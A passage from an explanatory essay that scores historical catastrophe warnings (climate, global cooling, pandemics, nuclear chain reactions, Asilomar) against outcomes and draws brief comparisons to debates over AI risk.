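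Sea level is harder to project because it depends on how quickly ice sheets melt and slide into the ocean. In 2012 Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues found that the sea had risen by 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, while the IPCC's best estimate was 2.0. A 2025 study by Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues found that the IPCC's second report had come closer. It had projected a rise of about 8 centimetres over thirty years, and the actual rise was about 9, although the report had underestimated the contribution from ice sheets. The IPCC's errors on sea level have mostly been underestimates.

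According to the World Meteorological Organization, 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the average for 1850 to 1900, and 2025 was about 1.44°C warmer. A single year's temperature depends partly on El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. An annual assessment led by Piers Forster put the human contribution at 1.36°C in 2024.

Scientists disagree about whether warming has sped up. From the 1970s to the early 2010s it ran at slightly under 0.2°C per decade. In 2024 Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues tested the records up to 2023 and found no clear change in the rate since the 1970s, but they calculated that their test could detect only an increase of at least 55 percent. Grant Foster and Rahmstorf later subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun, which made the record less erratic. They found a significant acceleration, to about 0.35°C per decade over the most recent ten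 years.

Some acceleration in warming would be consistent with the models, because governments have been cutting the air pollution that cools the planet. Hansen goes further and argues that climate sensitivity is about 4.5°C, a figure many other climate scientists reject. Ten years is a short period for judging which view is right.

### The supposed consensus on global cooling

Climate papers published from 1965 to 1979 pointed to warming more often than cooling, although people who doubt warnings about climate or AI often say that scientists in the 1970s predicted an ice age. Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008), in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, searched journals from those years for papers about climate over the coming decades or century. They found 7 that pointed to cooling, 44 that pointed to warming and 20 that were neutral. The cooling papers received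 12 percent of the citations.

Their categories are broad, so a paper that only calculated the effect of doubled carbon dioxide counted as a warming paper, even if it made no forecast for a particular year. Their list has five warming papers and three cooling papers through 1971, and 31 and two from 1975 to 1979. A reader in 1971 could reasonably have been unsure, but there was nothing like a consensus on cooling, let alone one as strong as surveys find today on human-caused warming.

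The cooling papers had some basis, since temperatures had fallen and aerosols do cool the Earth. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that four times as much aerosol might be enough to trigger an ice age. Critics soon showed that the calculation overestimated the cooling and underestimated the effect of carbon dioxide, and Schneider helped to correct it. Their projection has a temperature score of 0.19, the lowest of the seventeen.

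Another source of confusion was the natural cycle of ice ages, which takes many thousands of years. In 1973 *Science Digest* told readers to brace themselves for another ice age "soon", then explained that this could mean anything from two centuries to 2,000 years. In 2003 a former US energy secretary quoted a 1972 report as if it predicted imminent cooling. He left out its estimate that the next ice age was 20,000 years away, and the following sentence, which said that human activity might already have changed the pattern.

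Global cooling was therefore a false alarm, but one raised in magazines and popular books and supported by only a minority of researchers. In *The Cooling* (1976), the journalist Lowell Ponte wrote that cooling could lead to billions of deaths by 2050. The climatologist Reid Bryson, who was himself worried about cooling, warned in the book's preface that he could accept very few of its pages without questioning their accuracy or balance.

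### Famine, migration and collapse

Forecasts of what a changing climate would do to people have a much worse record than forecasts of temperature. In 1975 *Newsweek* reported that meteorologists almost unanimously believed cooling would reduce farm output for the rest of the century. Instead, world cereal production grew about 50% by 2000.

Forecasters made similar mistakes about warming. In 2005 researchers at the United Nations University warned that there could be 50 million environmental refugees by 2010. The UN Environment Programme later published a map of where they would come from, then removed it in 2011 after a journalist pointed out that several of those places had gained population. The original warning is hard to score, however, because the count depends on who qualifies as a refugee. Floods and storms drove about 38 million people from their homes in 2010 alone, but most stayed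 in their own countries and many soon returned.

The IPCC wrote in 2007 that harvests from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to 50 percent by 2020. Drought cut Morocco's cereal harvest by more than half in 2020, but the next year's harvest was more than three times as large. The statement was right about what one bad year could do, but wrong as the forecast of lasting decline that many readers took it to be.

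Predictions of collapse did even worse. In 2004 *The Observer*, a British newspaper, reported on a study for the Pentagon and claimed that Britain would have a "Siberian" climate by 2020, with famine and rioting around the world. The study had described an extreme scenario, not an expected one. In 2006 James Lovelock, a respected British scientist, wrote that billions would die before the end of the century and that the few survivors would live in the Arctic. He meant this literally, but six years later he said he had been alarmist.

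These failures do not mean that warming is harmless. A 2021 study led by Ariel Ortiz-Bobea estimated that climate change had made the world's farms about 21 percent less productive than they would have been without it. Farmers still grew much more food than in the 1960s because better seeds, fertiliser and irrigation outweighed the loss. People could therefore be right that warming would damage farming even if they were wrong to predict famine.

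Physical forecasts have several advantages. Researchers can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and the planet's energy budget limits how much the average temperature can change. Averaging over the whole world smooths out local weather, which is why Charney's panel gave a global figure but declined to predict regional changes. Publishing a forecast also doesn't change how much heat carbon dioxide absorbs.

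A famine forecast has to get all of that right, and also local rainfall, how crops respond, what farmers plant instead, whether traders can bring in grain, and whether a government helps. If there are five such steps, and each is 80 percent likely to be right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is only 33 percent. People also respond to shortages, and sometimes to the forecast itself, so the past is a poor guide to how any step will go. The AI catastrophe claim has the same difficulty, because it depends on what companies and governments do as well as on how the systems behave.

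Even in the temperature projections, the errors often came from wrong assumptions about human behaviour. Most of the old models that Hausfather and colleagues evaluated overestimated future carbon dioxide, and some had it growing up to twice as fast as it did. People can also do worse than forecasters expect. Callendar predicted only about a third of the warming that occurred, because he did not foresee how much more fuel people would burn.

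## Precedent and exercises: pandemic warnings, right and overestimated

Unlike climate scientists, who could calculate how much heat carbon dioxide absorbs, experts who warn of pandemics cannot calculate when an animal virus will start spreading among people. They rely on past outbreaks, samples of circulating viruses, and exercises in which officials act out an imaginary epidemic. The same kinds of evidence have led them both to some well-known overestimates and to warnings that came true within months.

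### Fort Dix, 1976

On 13 February 1976 the virologist Edwin Kilbourne wrote in the *New York Times* that influenza pandemics occurred roughly every 11 years and that another might be close. The same day, as he recalled in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, he learned that soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, had caught a swine flu virus. It resembled the 1918 pandemic virus, which had killed as many as 50 million people.

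*Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) describes the investigation. Doctors identified 13 patients, one of whom died. Blood tests suggested that about 230 recruits had caught the virus, or 142 on a stricter count, and the patients investigators interviewed had not been near pigs. The virus was therefore passing from person to person. But the recruits were living in crowded quarters in bitter cold, and nobody isolated the virus outside the base.

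In March 1976 a federal advisory committee recommended vaccinating the public against swine flu. People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus, and for once manufacturers had time to make a vaccine before the next flu season. They had to start soon, because the vaccine was grown in fertilised eggs and farmers were about to slaughter the roosters needed to produce them. In a memo to the health secretary, officials argued that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness" (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*), and President Gerald Ford agreed.

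That autumn 45 million people received the vaccine in ten weeks. The pandemic did not come, but some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December. According to *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination*, the vaccine caused about ten extra cases per million people vaccinated, which would be about 450 in all. If 3 to 10 percent of these patients died, as is usual for the disease, the vaccine killed between 14 and 45 people. A review of past false alarms counts the programme among four regulatory false positives, meaning those on which a government acted.

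The vaccine was safe enough that even a small chance of a pandemic could have justified giving it. The fairly mild pandemic of 1968 killed about 500 Americans per million. Suppose vaccination would have prevented half of those deaths and the vaccine killed one person per million. Vaccinating everyone would then save lives on average if the chance of a pandemic was above 1 in 250.

That calculation compares vaccination with doing nothing, but one member of the committee had proposed making and storing the vaccine. By April there was some evidence for waiting. Doctors had tested 95 more patients at Fort Dix in February without finding the virus, and none of 39 new recruits caught it over the following five weeks. Officials were not reassured, because in spring 1918 an outbreak at an army camp had come months before the main wave. They also feared that the virus would spread faster than they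 could vaccinate, which was reasonable, since ten weeks of vaccination later reached only about a fifth of Americans. Still, the decision to make the vaccine in spring looks better in hindsight than the decision to inject it in autumn, when no one had found the virus for eight months.

### Between 5 and 150 million

In 2005 a different influenza virus, H5N1, was killing poultry across Asia and occasionally infecting people who handled the birds. On 29 September David Nabarro, the United Nations' newly appointed influenza coordinator, told reporters that a pandemic could kill "anything from 5 to 150 million" people.

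In the United Nations' *Press Conference by UN System Senior Coordinator for Avian, Human Influenza* (2005), Nabarro gave this range for any influenza pandemic, though people often remember it as a forecast for H5N1. He said the result would depend on how well governments prepared. But he also said he was almost certain that a pandemic would come soon, and RFE/RL (2005) quoted him as saying that a mutated form of H5N1 would probably cause it.

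The next day the World Health Organization (WHO) distanced itself from the upper figure and called 2 million to 7.4 million deaths a reasonable working forecast, Dawn reported. Its spokesman added, "You could pick almost any number," according to News On 6's *U.N. health agency* (2005). CIDRAP's *Scale of flu pandemic not predictable, WHO says* (2004) had already listed expert estimates from 2 million to 177 million deaths, and one researcher's suggestion that a billion people might die.

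Most of the disagreement came from the choice of precedent. The 1968 pandemic killed 1 million to 3 million people when the world's population was about 3.5 billion. The same death rate among the 6.5 billion people alive in 2005 gives roughly 2 million to 6 million deaths. The 1918 pandemic killed up to 2.8 percent of humanity, which in 2005 would have been about 180 million people. Nabarro's range runs approximately from the 1968 figure to the 1918 figure, and nothing known about H5N1 in 2005 could have narrowed it.

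### Fatality rates from the sickest patients

The suggestion of a billion deaths relied on H5N1's death rate among recently confirmed patients, which was 72 percent. Klaus Stöhr, who ran WHO's influenza programme, rejected the suggestion because doctors had probably missed milder cases.

Early estimates of the fatality rate are too high for almost every new disease. Doctors first notice the people who are sick enough to go to hospital, so they count nearly all the deaths but only a fraction of the infections. At Fort Dix, one death among 13 identified patients gave a fatality rate of 8 percent, but about 230 recruits had been infected, which lowers the rate to 0.4 percent.

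Suppose that a virus infects 10,000 people, makes 100 of them severely ill and kills 20. The true fatality rate is 0.2 percent. If doctors test everyone who is severely ill but only 2 percent of the other 9,900, they will find 298 cases. The apparent fatality rate is 20 divided by 298, or 6.7 percent, more than 30 times the true rate.

Early fatality rates can also be too low, because some patients who will die are still alive when researchers calculate the rate. In a fast-growing outbreak, most patients have only recently fallen ill. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, early estimates put the fatality rate at about 4 percent, but nearly 10 percent of patients eventually died. SARS made most infected people clearly ill, so there were few mild cases to miss.

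Even an accurate fatality rate for people who catch H5N1 from birds may not apply to a pandemic. The virus would have to change to spread easily between people, and the changed virus might be less deadly or just as deadly.

### The pandemic of 2009

Nabarro's prediction of another influenza pandemic came true in less than four years. But the virus came from pigs, and doctors first recognised it in Mexico and California while much of the world's attention was on Asian poultry.

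| | Planning figure for deaths | Confirmed deaths | Later modelled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Up to 65,000 (July 2009) | 457 | |
| United States | 30,000–90,000 (August 2009) | | About 12,500 |
| World | 2–7.4 million (WHO's 2005 figure for any influenza pandemic) | About 18,500 | 151,700–575,400 |

The British figure was a "reasonable worst case", an upper limit for planning that newspapers often reported as a forecast. Officials assumed that 30 percent of the country's 62 million people would fall ill and that 0.35 percent of those would die:

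62,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.0035 ≈ 65,000

This was a natural assumption, because early research in Mexico had estimated a fatality rate of about 0.4 percent. By the end of the year, researchers who had allowed for undiagnosed cases in England estimated a rate of about 0.026 percent. With that rate, the same calculation gives about 4,800 deaths. As officials learned more about mild cases, they reduced their worst case to 19,000 deaths in September and 1,000 in October.

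The 18,500 confirmed deaths usually cited by critics who call 2009 a false alarm are also misleading, because most people who died of the virus never had a laboratory test. Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the virus had killed about 284,500 people in its first year, 15 times the confirmed number, and that 80 percent of them were under 65. The warning of a pandemic was right, but the expected death toll was several times too high, since even their highest estimate is less than a third of the lowest figure WHO had used for planning.

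### Warnings before COVID-19

In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* warned of "a rapidly moving, highly lethal pandemic of a respiratory pathogen" that could kill 50 million to 80 million people. The board, a group of health officials and former political leaders, wrote the report at the request of WHO and the World Bank. COVID-19 appeared about three months later.

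The Board was right about a good deal besides the pandemic itself. It warned that most national health systems could not cope with a large influx of patients, that countries would keep scarce medical supplies for themselves, and that misinformation would hinder disease control. It wanted manufacturers to be able to start making vaccines within days of receiving a virus's genetic sequence. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine about that quickly in January 2020, though regulators did not authorise it until December. The Board gave governments until September 2020 to show progress on its recommendations, and by the end of that month COVID-19 had killed about a million people.

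The Board based its estimated death toll on the 1918 influenza pandemic. At that pandemic's death rate, more than 200 million people would have died in a population the size of 2019's, so the Board's figure assumed that far fewer of the people infected would die. WHO later estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, less than a third of the Board's lower figure. The Board's economic warning was closer. It cited World Bank estimates that a moderate influenza pandemic would cost 2.2 percent of the world's output and that one like 1918's would cost up to 4.8 percent. World output fell by about 3 percent in 2020.

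The Board used influenza as its main example, but also noted that researchers had made very little progress on drugs and vaccines for other respiratory diseases. In 2007 Vincent Cheng and colleagues in Hong Kong had given a more specific warning, describing SARS-like viruses in horseshoe bats, together with the eating of exotic mammals in southern China, as "a time bomb". They were right about the family of virus, but the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, so it isn't clear whether they were also right about its route into people.

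Officials and researchers had also rehearsed for a pandemic:

| Exercise | Imaginary disease | Deaths in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnus, United Kingdom, 2016 | Influenza | Up to 400,000 in Britain |
| Crimson Contagion, United States, 2019 | Influenza from China | 586,000 in the United States |
| Event 201, New York, October 2019 | A new coronavirus from pigs in Brazil | 65 million worldwide |

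Event 201's scenario resembled the pandemic that followed, but its organisers said it was not a prediction. When people hold many exercises on different diseases, one will probably resemble the next pandemic, so a matching scenario is weak evidence of foresight. The weaknesses participants found are better evidence, because most did not depend on the choice of virus. In Crimson Contagion, American officials disagreed about who was in charge and could not obtain enough masks and ventilators, and both problems returned in 2020. Event 201's organisers were too pessimistic in assuming that no vaccine would be available in the first year.

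### Plans and rankings

Britain had planned for a pandemic for years, but almost entirely for influenza. The public inquiry into its response found that a coronavirus pandemic "was foreseeable" (The National, 2024). The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, said the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Ireland, 2024, *UK Government 'failed citizens' with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*). Ministers had not updated the influenza plan since 2011, and by 2019 the work recommended after Exercise Cygnus was two years behind schedule (The Week, *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*). The plan relied heavily on antiviral drugs and vaccines, neither of which existed for COVID-19 at first.

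The government was right to treat influenza as the most likely cause of a pandemic, since influenza had caused the respiratory pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, but it was wrong to dismiss everything else. Its 2017 risk register allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza but only about 100 from any other new infectious disease. By then two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already infected people in many countries.

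The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, was another attempt to measure preparedness. It scored 195 countries on their laboratories, hospitals, laws and plans. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and Britain came second. Gavin Yamey and Clare Wenham pointed out in *Time* that by June 2020 both were among the worst failures of the pandemic, and that the United States already had 122,300 more deaths than normal. New Zealand, which ranked 35th, had hardly any excess deaths.

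The GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* replied that the index's main finding had been that no country was fully prepared. That is true, but a ranking is supposed to show which countries are better prepared than others. The index also scored what a government had available, and could not show whether leaders would use it.

Early comparisons found the most infections and deaths in the countries whose capacities the index rated strongest, as Ledesma (2023) recounts. But those countries also tend to have older populations and to record deaths more completely. When Ledesma's team adjusted for such differences, higher scores were associated with fewer deaths, according to CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths*. Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index. Rich countries score well and have better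 hospitals, so part of the link may reflect wealth. The index probably measured something useful, but it was a poor guide to how the United States and Britain would perform.

### Some pandemic and this virus

These cases involve a general claim, that some pandemic will come, and a specific claim, that a particular virus will cause it. Hallett made the general claim in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), saying that there would be a next time. The American vaccination programme of 1976 depended on a specific claim.

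Suppose that the chance of a pandemic is 3 percent every year, slightly below the rate at which influenza pandemics have occurred since 1918. The chance of at least one pandemic in *n* years is:

1 − 0.97ⁿ

The probability is 26 percent over ten years, 78 percent over fifty and 95 percent over a century, so anyone who makes the general claim and waits long enough will almost certainly be right.

Now suppose that scientists warn about one new animal virus each year, and that half of all pandemics come from the virus they named that year. A typical warning then has a 1.5 percent chance of coming true, so over fifty years, fewer than one of their fifty warnings would be right on average. The scientists could still be doing their job well, since a virus they named would be much more likely to cause a pandemic than one they had ignored.

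Failed warnings about specific viruses are hardly evidence against the general warning that a pandemic will come. Equally, COVID-19 did not vindicate the warnings about H5N1. The general and specific warnings also justify different measures. Laboratories, hospital capacity and stores of masks are useful whichever virus arrives, while a vaccine for one virus may be wasted.

The general claim that another pandemic will come is easy to get right because it leaves out the date and the severity. Some experts have tried to add a date by calling a pandemic overdue, as Nabarro did in 2005. If the annual chance is constant, a pandemic is no more likely after a long quiet period. The chance might rise as older people die, because fewer of those left have antibodies to viruses that circulated decades ago. But the gaps between the last four influenza pandemics were 39, 11 and 41 years, far too irregular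 to use for predicting the next one. Kilbourne found an 11-year cycle only by counting a minor epidemic in the 1940s.

Experts can estimate an annual rate for pandemics because there have been several. There has never been an AI catastrophe, so there is no comparable record to support the general claim that AI will eventually cause one.

### H5N1 in late 2026

H5N1 is the specific warning that has lasted longest. From 2003 to 7 October 2026, WHO recorded 1,005 human cases in 25 countries and 479 deaths, a fatality rate of about 48 percent, according to figures reprinted by the blog Avian Flu Diary (2026). The rate has varied a great deal, as WHO's *Cumulative number of confirmed human cases for avian influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) shows:

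| Period | Confirmed cases | Deaths | Fatality rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2009 | 468 | 282 | 60% |
| 2010–2014 | 233 | 125 | 54% |
| 2015–2019 | 160 | 48 | 30% |
| 2020–2024 | 102 | 10 | 10% |
| 2025 | 30 | 12 | 40% |

The fall to 10 percent is partly due to the testing of mild cases. In 2024 the virus spread among American dairy cattle, and health workers tested farm workers who often had little more than sore eyes. Different strains were also circulating in different countries, so the table cannot show how much of the fall came from changes in the virus. Our World in Data's *Track confirmed human cases of H5N1 "bird flu" since 1997* cautions that laboratories test only a small fraction of possible cases.

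The United States reported five new cases in October and November 2026, three in Washington State and two in Oregon. One of the Washington patients died on 1 November, the first known death after exposure to infected dairy cattle (WHO, *Influenza A(H5N1)*, 2026). The five cases brought the US total since April 2024 to 76 (Avian Flu Diary, *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment*, 2026). Forty-six of those people had been exposed to dairy cattle and 24 to poultry farms. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted three deaths in all, had found no spread between people in the United States and still considered the risk to the public low (*H5 Bird Flu Update*, 2026).

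The 21 years since 2005 have passed without an H5N1 pandemic, which is some evidence about the size of the risk. Suppose one expert in 2005 put the annual chance of a pandemic at 10 percent and another put it at 1 percent. The chance of going 21 years without one was 0.9²¹, or 11 percent, if the first expert was right, and 81 percent if the second was. The lack of a pandemic therefore favours the lower estimate by about 7 to 1. This record barely helps to distinguish 1 percent from 0.1 percent, because an annual chance of 0.1 percent would have made 21 years without a pandemic 98 percent likely.

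This calculation assumes that the risk stayed the same, but the virus now infects cattle, which brings it into more contact with people than in 2005. Warnings may also have lowered the risk by prompting precautions, as with the ozone layer. Avian Flu Diary credits China's compulsory poultry vaccination, which began in 2017, with greatly reducing the spread of H5 viruses there.

The prediction that H5N1 would soon cause a pandemic was a false alarm, but 21 years without one have not refuted the claim that it still could. People who make that claim should give it an annual probability, because otherwise no number of years without a pandemic could count against it.

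## Theory before experiment: Szilard's chain reaction and alarms that failed

When the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about atomic bombs in 1933, nobody had seen a nuclear chain reaction or knew of a substance that could sustain one. Influenza experts, by contrast, could at least count past pandemics. Szilard's warning started from less evidence than any of the other correct warnings, which helps explain why people who warn about AI cite it so often.

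### Rutherford's moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke in Leicester about transmutation, or changing one element into another. According to the next day's *Times*, as quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he called it "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked to it for power was "talking moonshine".

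Reports of Rutherford's remark differ. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account in *Nature*, uses the phrase "the merest moonshine". A version on the quotation site Today in Science History refers only to "these atoms", and another limits the remark to the means then available. But according to a 1939 biography, Rutherford doubted that people would ever control atomic energy well enough to make it profitable, so it is unclear whether he was judging the methods of 1933 or all future ones.

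He was right about the methods of 1933. His colleagues were firing protons at lithium with energies of up to 700,000 electronvolts. Splitting a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts, or 24 times the proton's energy. But nuclei repel protons, because both are positively charged, and nearly all the protons missed. Even if one in a million had hit, the experimenters would have got back 0.0024 percent of the energy they put in.

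Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, and *Nature*'s account of the same lecture called neutrons a very powerful weapon of research.

The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, thinks Rutherford saw where this might lead and that his public scepticism was "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also mentions Rutherford's fear that people would release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. But this fear is weak evidence of concealment, since someone can dread a thing and still think it unlikely. If Jenkin is right, the moonshine remark is a poor example of an expert failing to see what was coming.

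### The idea and the patent

Szilard had left Germany that spring. The year before, he had read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he read about Rutherford's speech in the newspapers and thought about it as he walked around London. As he crossed the road at Southampton Row, it occurred to him that if an element absorbed one neutron and emitted two, a large enough mass of it "could sustain a nuclear chain reaction".

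Popular accounts date this to 12 September, the day after the speech. Szilard gave no day, and the historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the timing is disputed.

Whether a chain reaction grows depends on the multiplication factor, *k*, which is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If a reaction starts with *N*₀ neutrons, the number after *n* generations is:

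*N* = *N*₀ × *k*ⁿ

A reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons will have died out after a hundred generations if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is exactly 1, there will still be 1,000 neutrons, and if it is 1.1, there will be nearly 14 million. A physicist whom Szilard visited in 1939 explained in an interview for Web of Stories that with a *k* of 2, one neutron becomes about a thousand after ten steps and a million after twenty.

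In a block of uranium, *k* is the average number of neutrons that each split nucleus releases, multiplied by the share of them that split another nucleus. Each split releases about 2.5 neutrons, so *k* reaches 1 when 40 percent of them split another nucleus. The rest escape through the surface, or other atoms absorb them. A larger block loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so there is a critical mass below which the reaction dies out.

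Szilard worked out much of this before he had an element to apply it to. He started applying for patents in March 1934 and assigned the one on chain reactions to the British Admiralty, because only the government could keep a patent secret. The patent stayed secret until 1949.

Wellerstein finds the patent "kind of a confused mess". In one scheme, carbon and beryllium pass neutrons back and forth with the help of a double neutron that nobody had observed. Each reaction leads to only one more, so *k* is 1 at best. In another, beryllium absorbs one neutron and releases two, but this uses up energy instead of producing it. Szilard mentioned uranium and thorium in an early draft as examples of unstable elements, but removed the passage. Wellerstein concludes that a reader in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed the idea.

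Szilard had picked beryllium because an error in the published mass of helium made the beryllium nucleus seem heavy enough to fall apart. He then wanted to test all 92 elements one by one and asked the chemist Chaim Weizmann for the £2,000 he needed. Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. The search might well have succeeded, because Enrico Fermi was already splitting uranium in Rome that year without realising it.

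Szilard next suspected indium, and his experiments ruled it out. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. The same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported that uranium hit by neutrons produced a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the nucleus had split in two, a process called fission. Szilard heard about fission in January and cancelled his letter.

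### The neutron count

Szilard saw at once that the fragments ought to give off neutrons. Fermi, who had just moved to Columbia University, thought of this too, but when he heard that Szilard wanted to keep it secret, he answered "Nuts!" Asked to explain, he said there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, perhaps 10 percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

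Szilard thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while to Szilard it meant assuming it would happen and taking precautions.

They could settle part of the question quickly. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend, rented a gram of radium and sent to Oxford for a block of beryllium. Together the radium and beryllium produced slow neutrons, so any fast neutrons had to come from the uranium. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected fast neutrons in an afternoon. Fermi's group and a French team under Frédéric Joliot independently reached the same result. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, all three experiments pointed to about two neutrons for each one absorbed. Szilard later said he had little doubt that night that the world "was headed for grief".

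This still did not prove that a chain reaction would work. With two neutrons per fission, half of them would have to split another nucleus, and nobody knew whether that was possible. Fermi's team in Chicago first sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942. By then the United States had committed to building a bomb, based mainly on pen-and-paper calculations, as Windows on Theory's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* points out.

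### The attempt at secrecy

Szilard had proposed as early as 1935 that physicists keep such research secret by sharing dangerous results privately among a few countries. He expected people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes how close Szilard came to succeeding four years later.

By early April 1939, the Columbia physicists had asked a journal to hold back their papers, a group in Washington had promised to cooperate, and two leading British physicists had agreed to help. Fermi disliked the plan but accepted the majority's decision. Joliot refused. His team had already published the news that fission releases neutrons, and a press report misled them into thinking that Americans had announced it even earlier. They also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, which, as far as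 they knew, came from two refugees with little standing.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. It was too high and made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and both countries started research programmes.

Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. His department head persuaded him not to publish the result. German physicists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

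The physicists who doubted in 1939 that anyone would soon build a bomb had a good argument, because they were picturing tons of natural uranium, and no such bomb would have worked. Even Szilard, in a memorandum for President Roosevelt that August, expected bombs to be too heavy for an aeroplane. In 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a small amount of uranium-235, a rare kind of uranium, would be enough.

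### What the story shows about AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has told the story of Rutherford and Szilard to colleagues who consider superhuman AI impossible. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he liked the example until he saw that it had the same form as the coffee argument he was attacking. Both rely on a single case, the sceptics on a fear that proved groundless and Russell on a denial that proved wrong. Alexander added that people have also correctly called things impossible, such as perpetual motion machines. One mistaken denial therefore gives no reason to expect that the denial of superhuman AI is mistaken too.

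He is right about the form of the arguments, since both sides picked their example because of how it turned out. One counterexample can refute only a claim that there are no exceptions. Hardly anyone believes that every fear comes true, so the coffee story refutes almost nobody. But some people do treat a famous expert's "impossible" as final, and the Rutherford story has some force against them.

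Rutherford and the doubters of 1939 had sound arguments about the methods they considered and left out the ones that worked. Rutherford's argument covered protons, but neutrons released the energy. The doubters had natural uranium in mind, but the bombs of 1945 used either uranium-235 or plutonium, an element not yet discovered in 1939. By contrast, the case against perpetual motion rests on the conservation of energy, which applies to every possible machine. People can check in advance whether an expert has ruled out every route or only the known ones.

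An expert's dismissal of the known routes is weak evidence that an idea will never work. Suppose experts dismiss 95 of every 100 ideas that will never work, and 70 of every 100 that will work once somebody makes a missing discovery. An idea that will never work is then less than 1.4 times as likely to be dismissed as one that will. But if only one such idea in fifty ever works, a dismissed idea is still very probably a dead end, as Szilard's beryllium was.

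Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story for other reasons in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of their 2025 book on AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their version features Rabi's reply to Fermi. Rabi's point about decisions would have held even if uranium had released no neutrons, but it requires a defensible probability, and Fermi's 10 percent concerned something that he and Szilard could measure within weeks.

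*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the same website, contrasts what the physicists understood with what AI developers understand. A small share of the neutrons from fission emerge seconds late, and these make a reactor slow enough to control. If *k* rises about 0.65 percent above 1, the prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, and it runs away. Fermi's team knew this before they built their reactor. The comparison is fair as a warning about building things without a theory, but the lack of a theory is not evidence that disaster will follow.

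### Setting fire to the air

Other insiders have used theory to warn of catastrophes that did not happen. In July 1942 physicists met in Berkeley to discuss the design of an atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked whether the explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the whole atmosphere would burn.

Here too the question was whether a reaction could sustain itself. Hans Bethe soon calculated that it could not, because hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller version of the argument in a 1946 report. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused about as readily as possible, and still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. They recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental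 support.

Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been above three in a million. Bethe denied that anyone had calculated such a probability. Bethe's version is more plausible, because an energy balance shows whether the air can burn but doesn't produce a probability.

The first test, in July 1945, did not ignite the air. But the physicists could not have used a test to check whether the bomb was safe, since a bad result would have killed everyone. They had to rely on theory, which is sometimes wrong. In 1954 American designers expected about 6 megatons from a hydrogen bomb and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react. The atmospheric calculation was safer because it used a pessimistic limit instead of a best estimate, which can be wrong in either direction.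 The limit would fail only if the physicists had overlooked some other way for air to burn.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which caused tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of work.

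About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with rules. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be. For many experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines in 1976.

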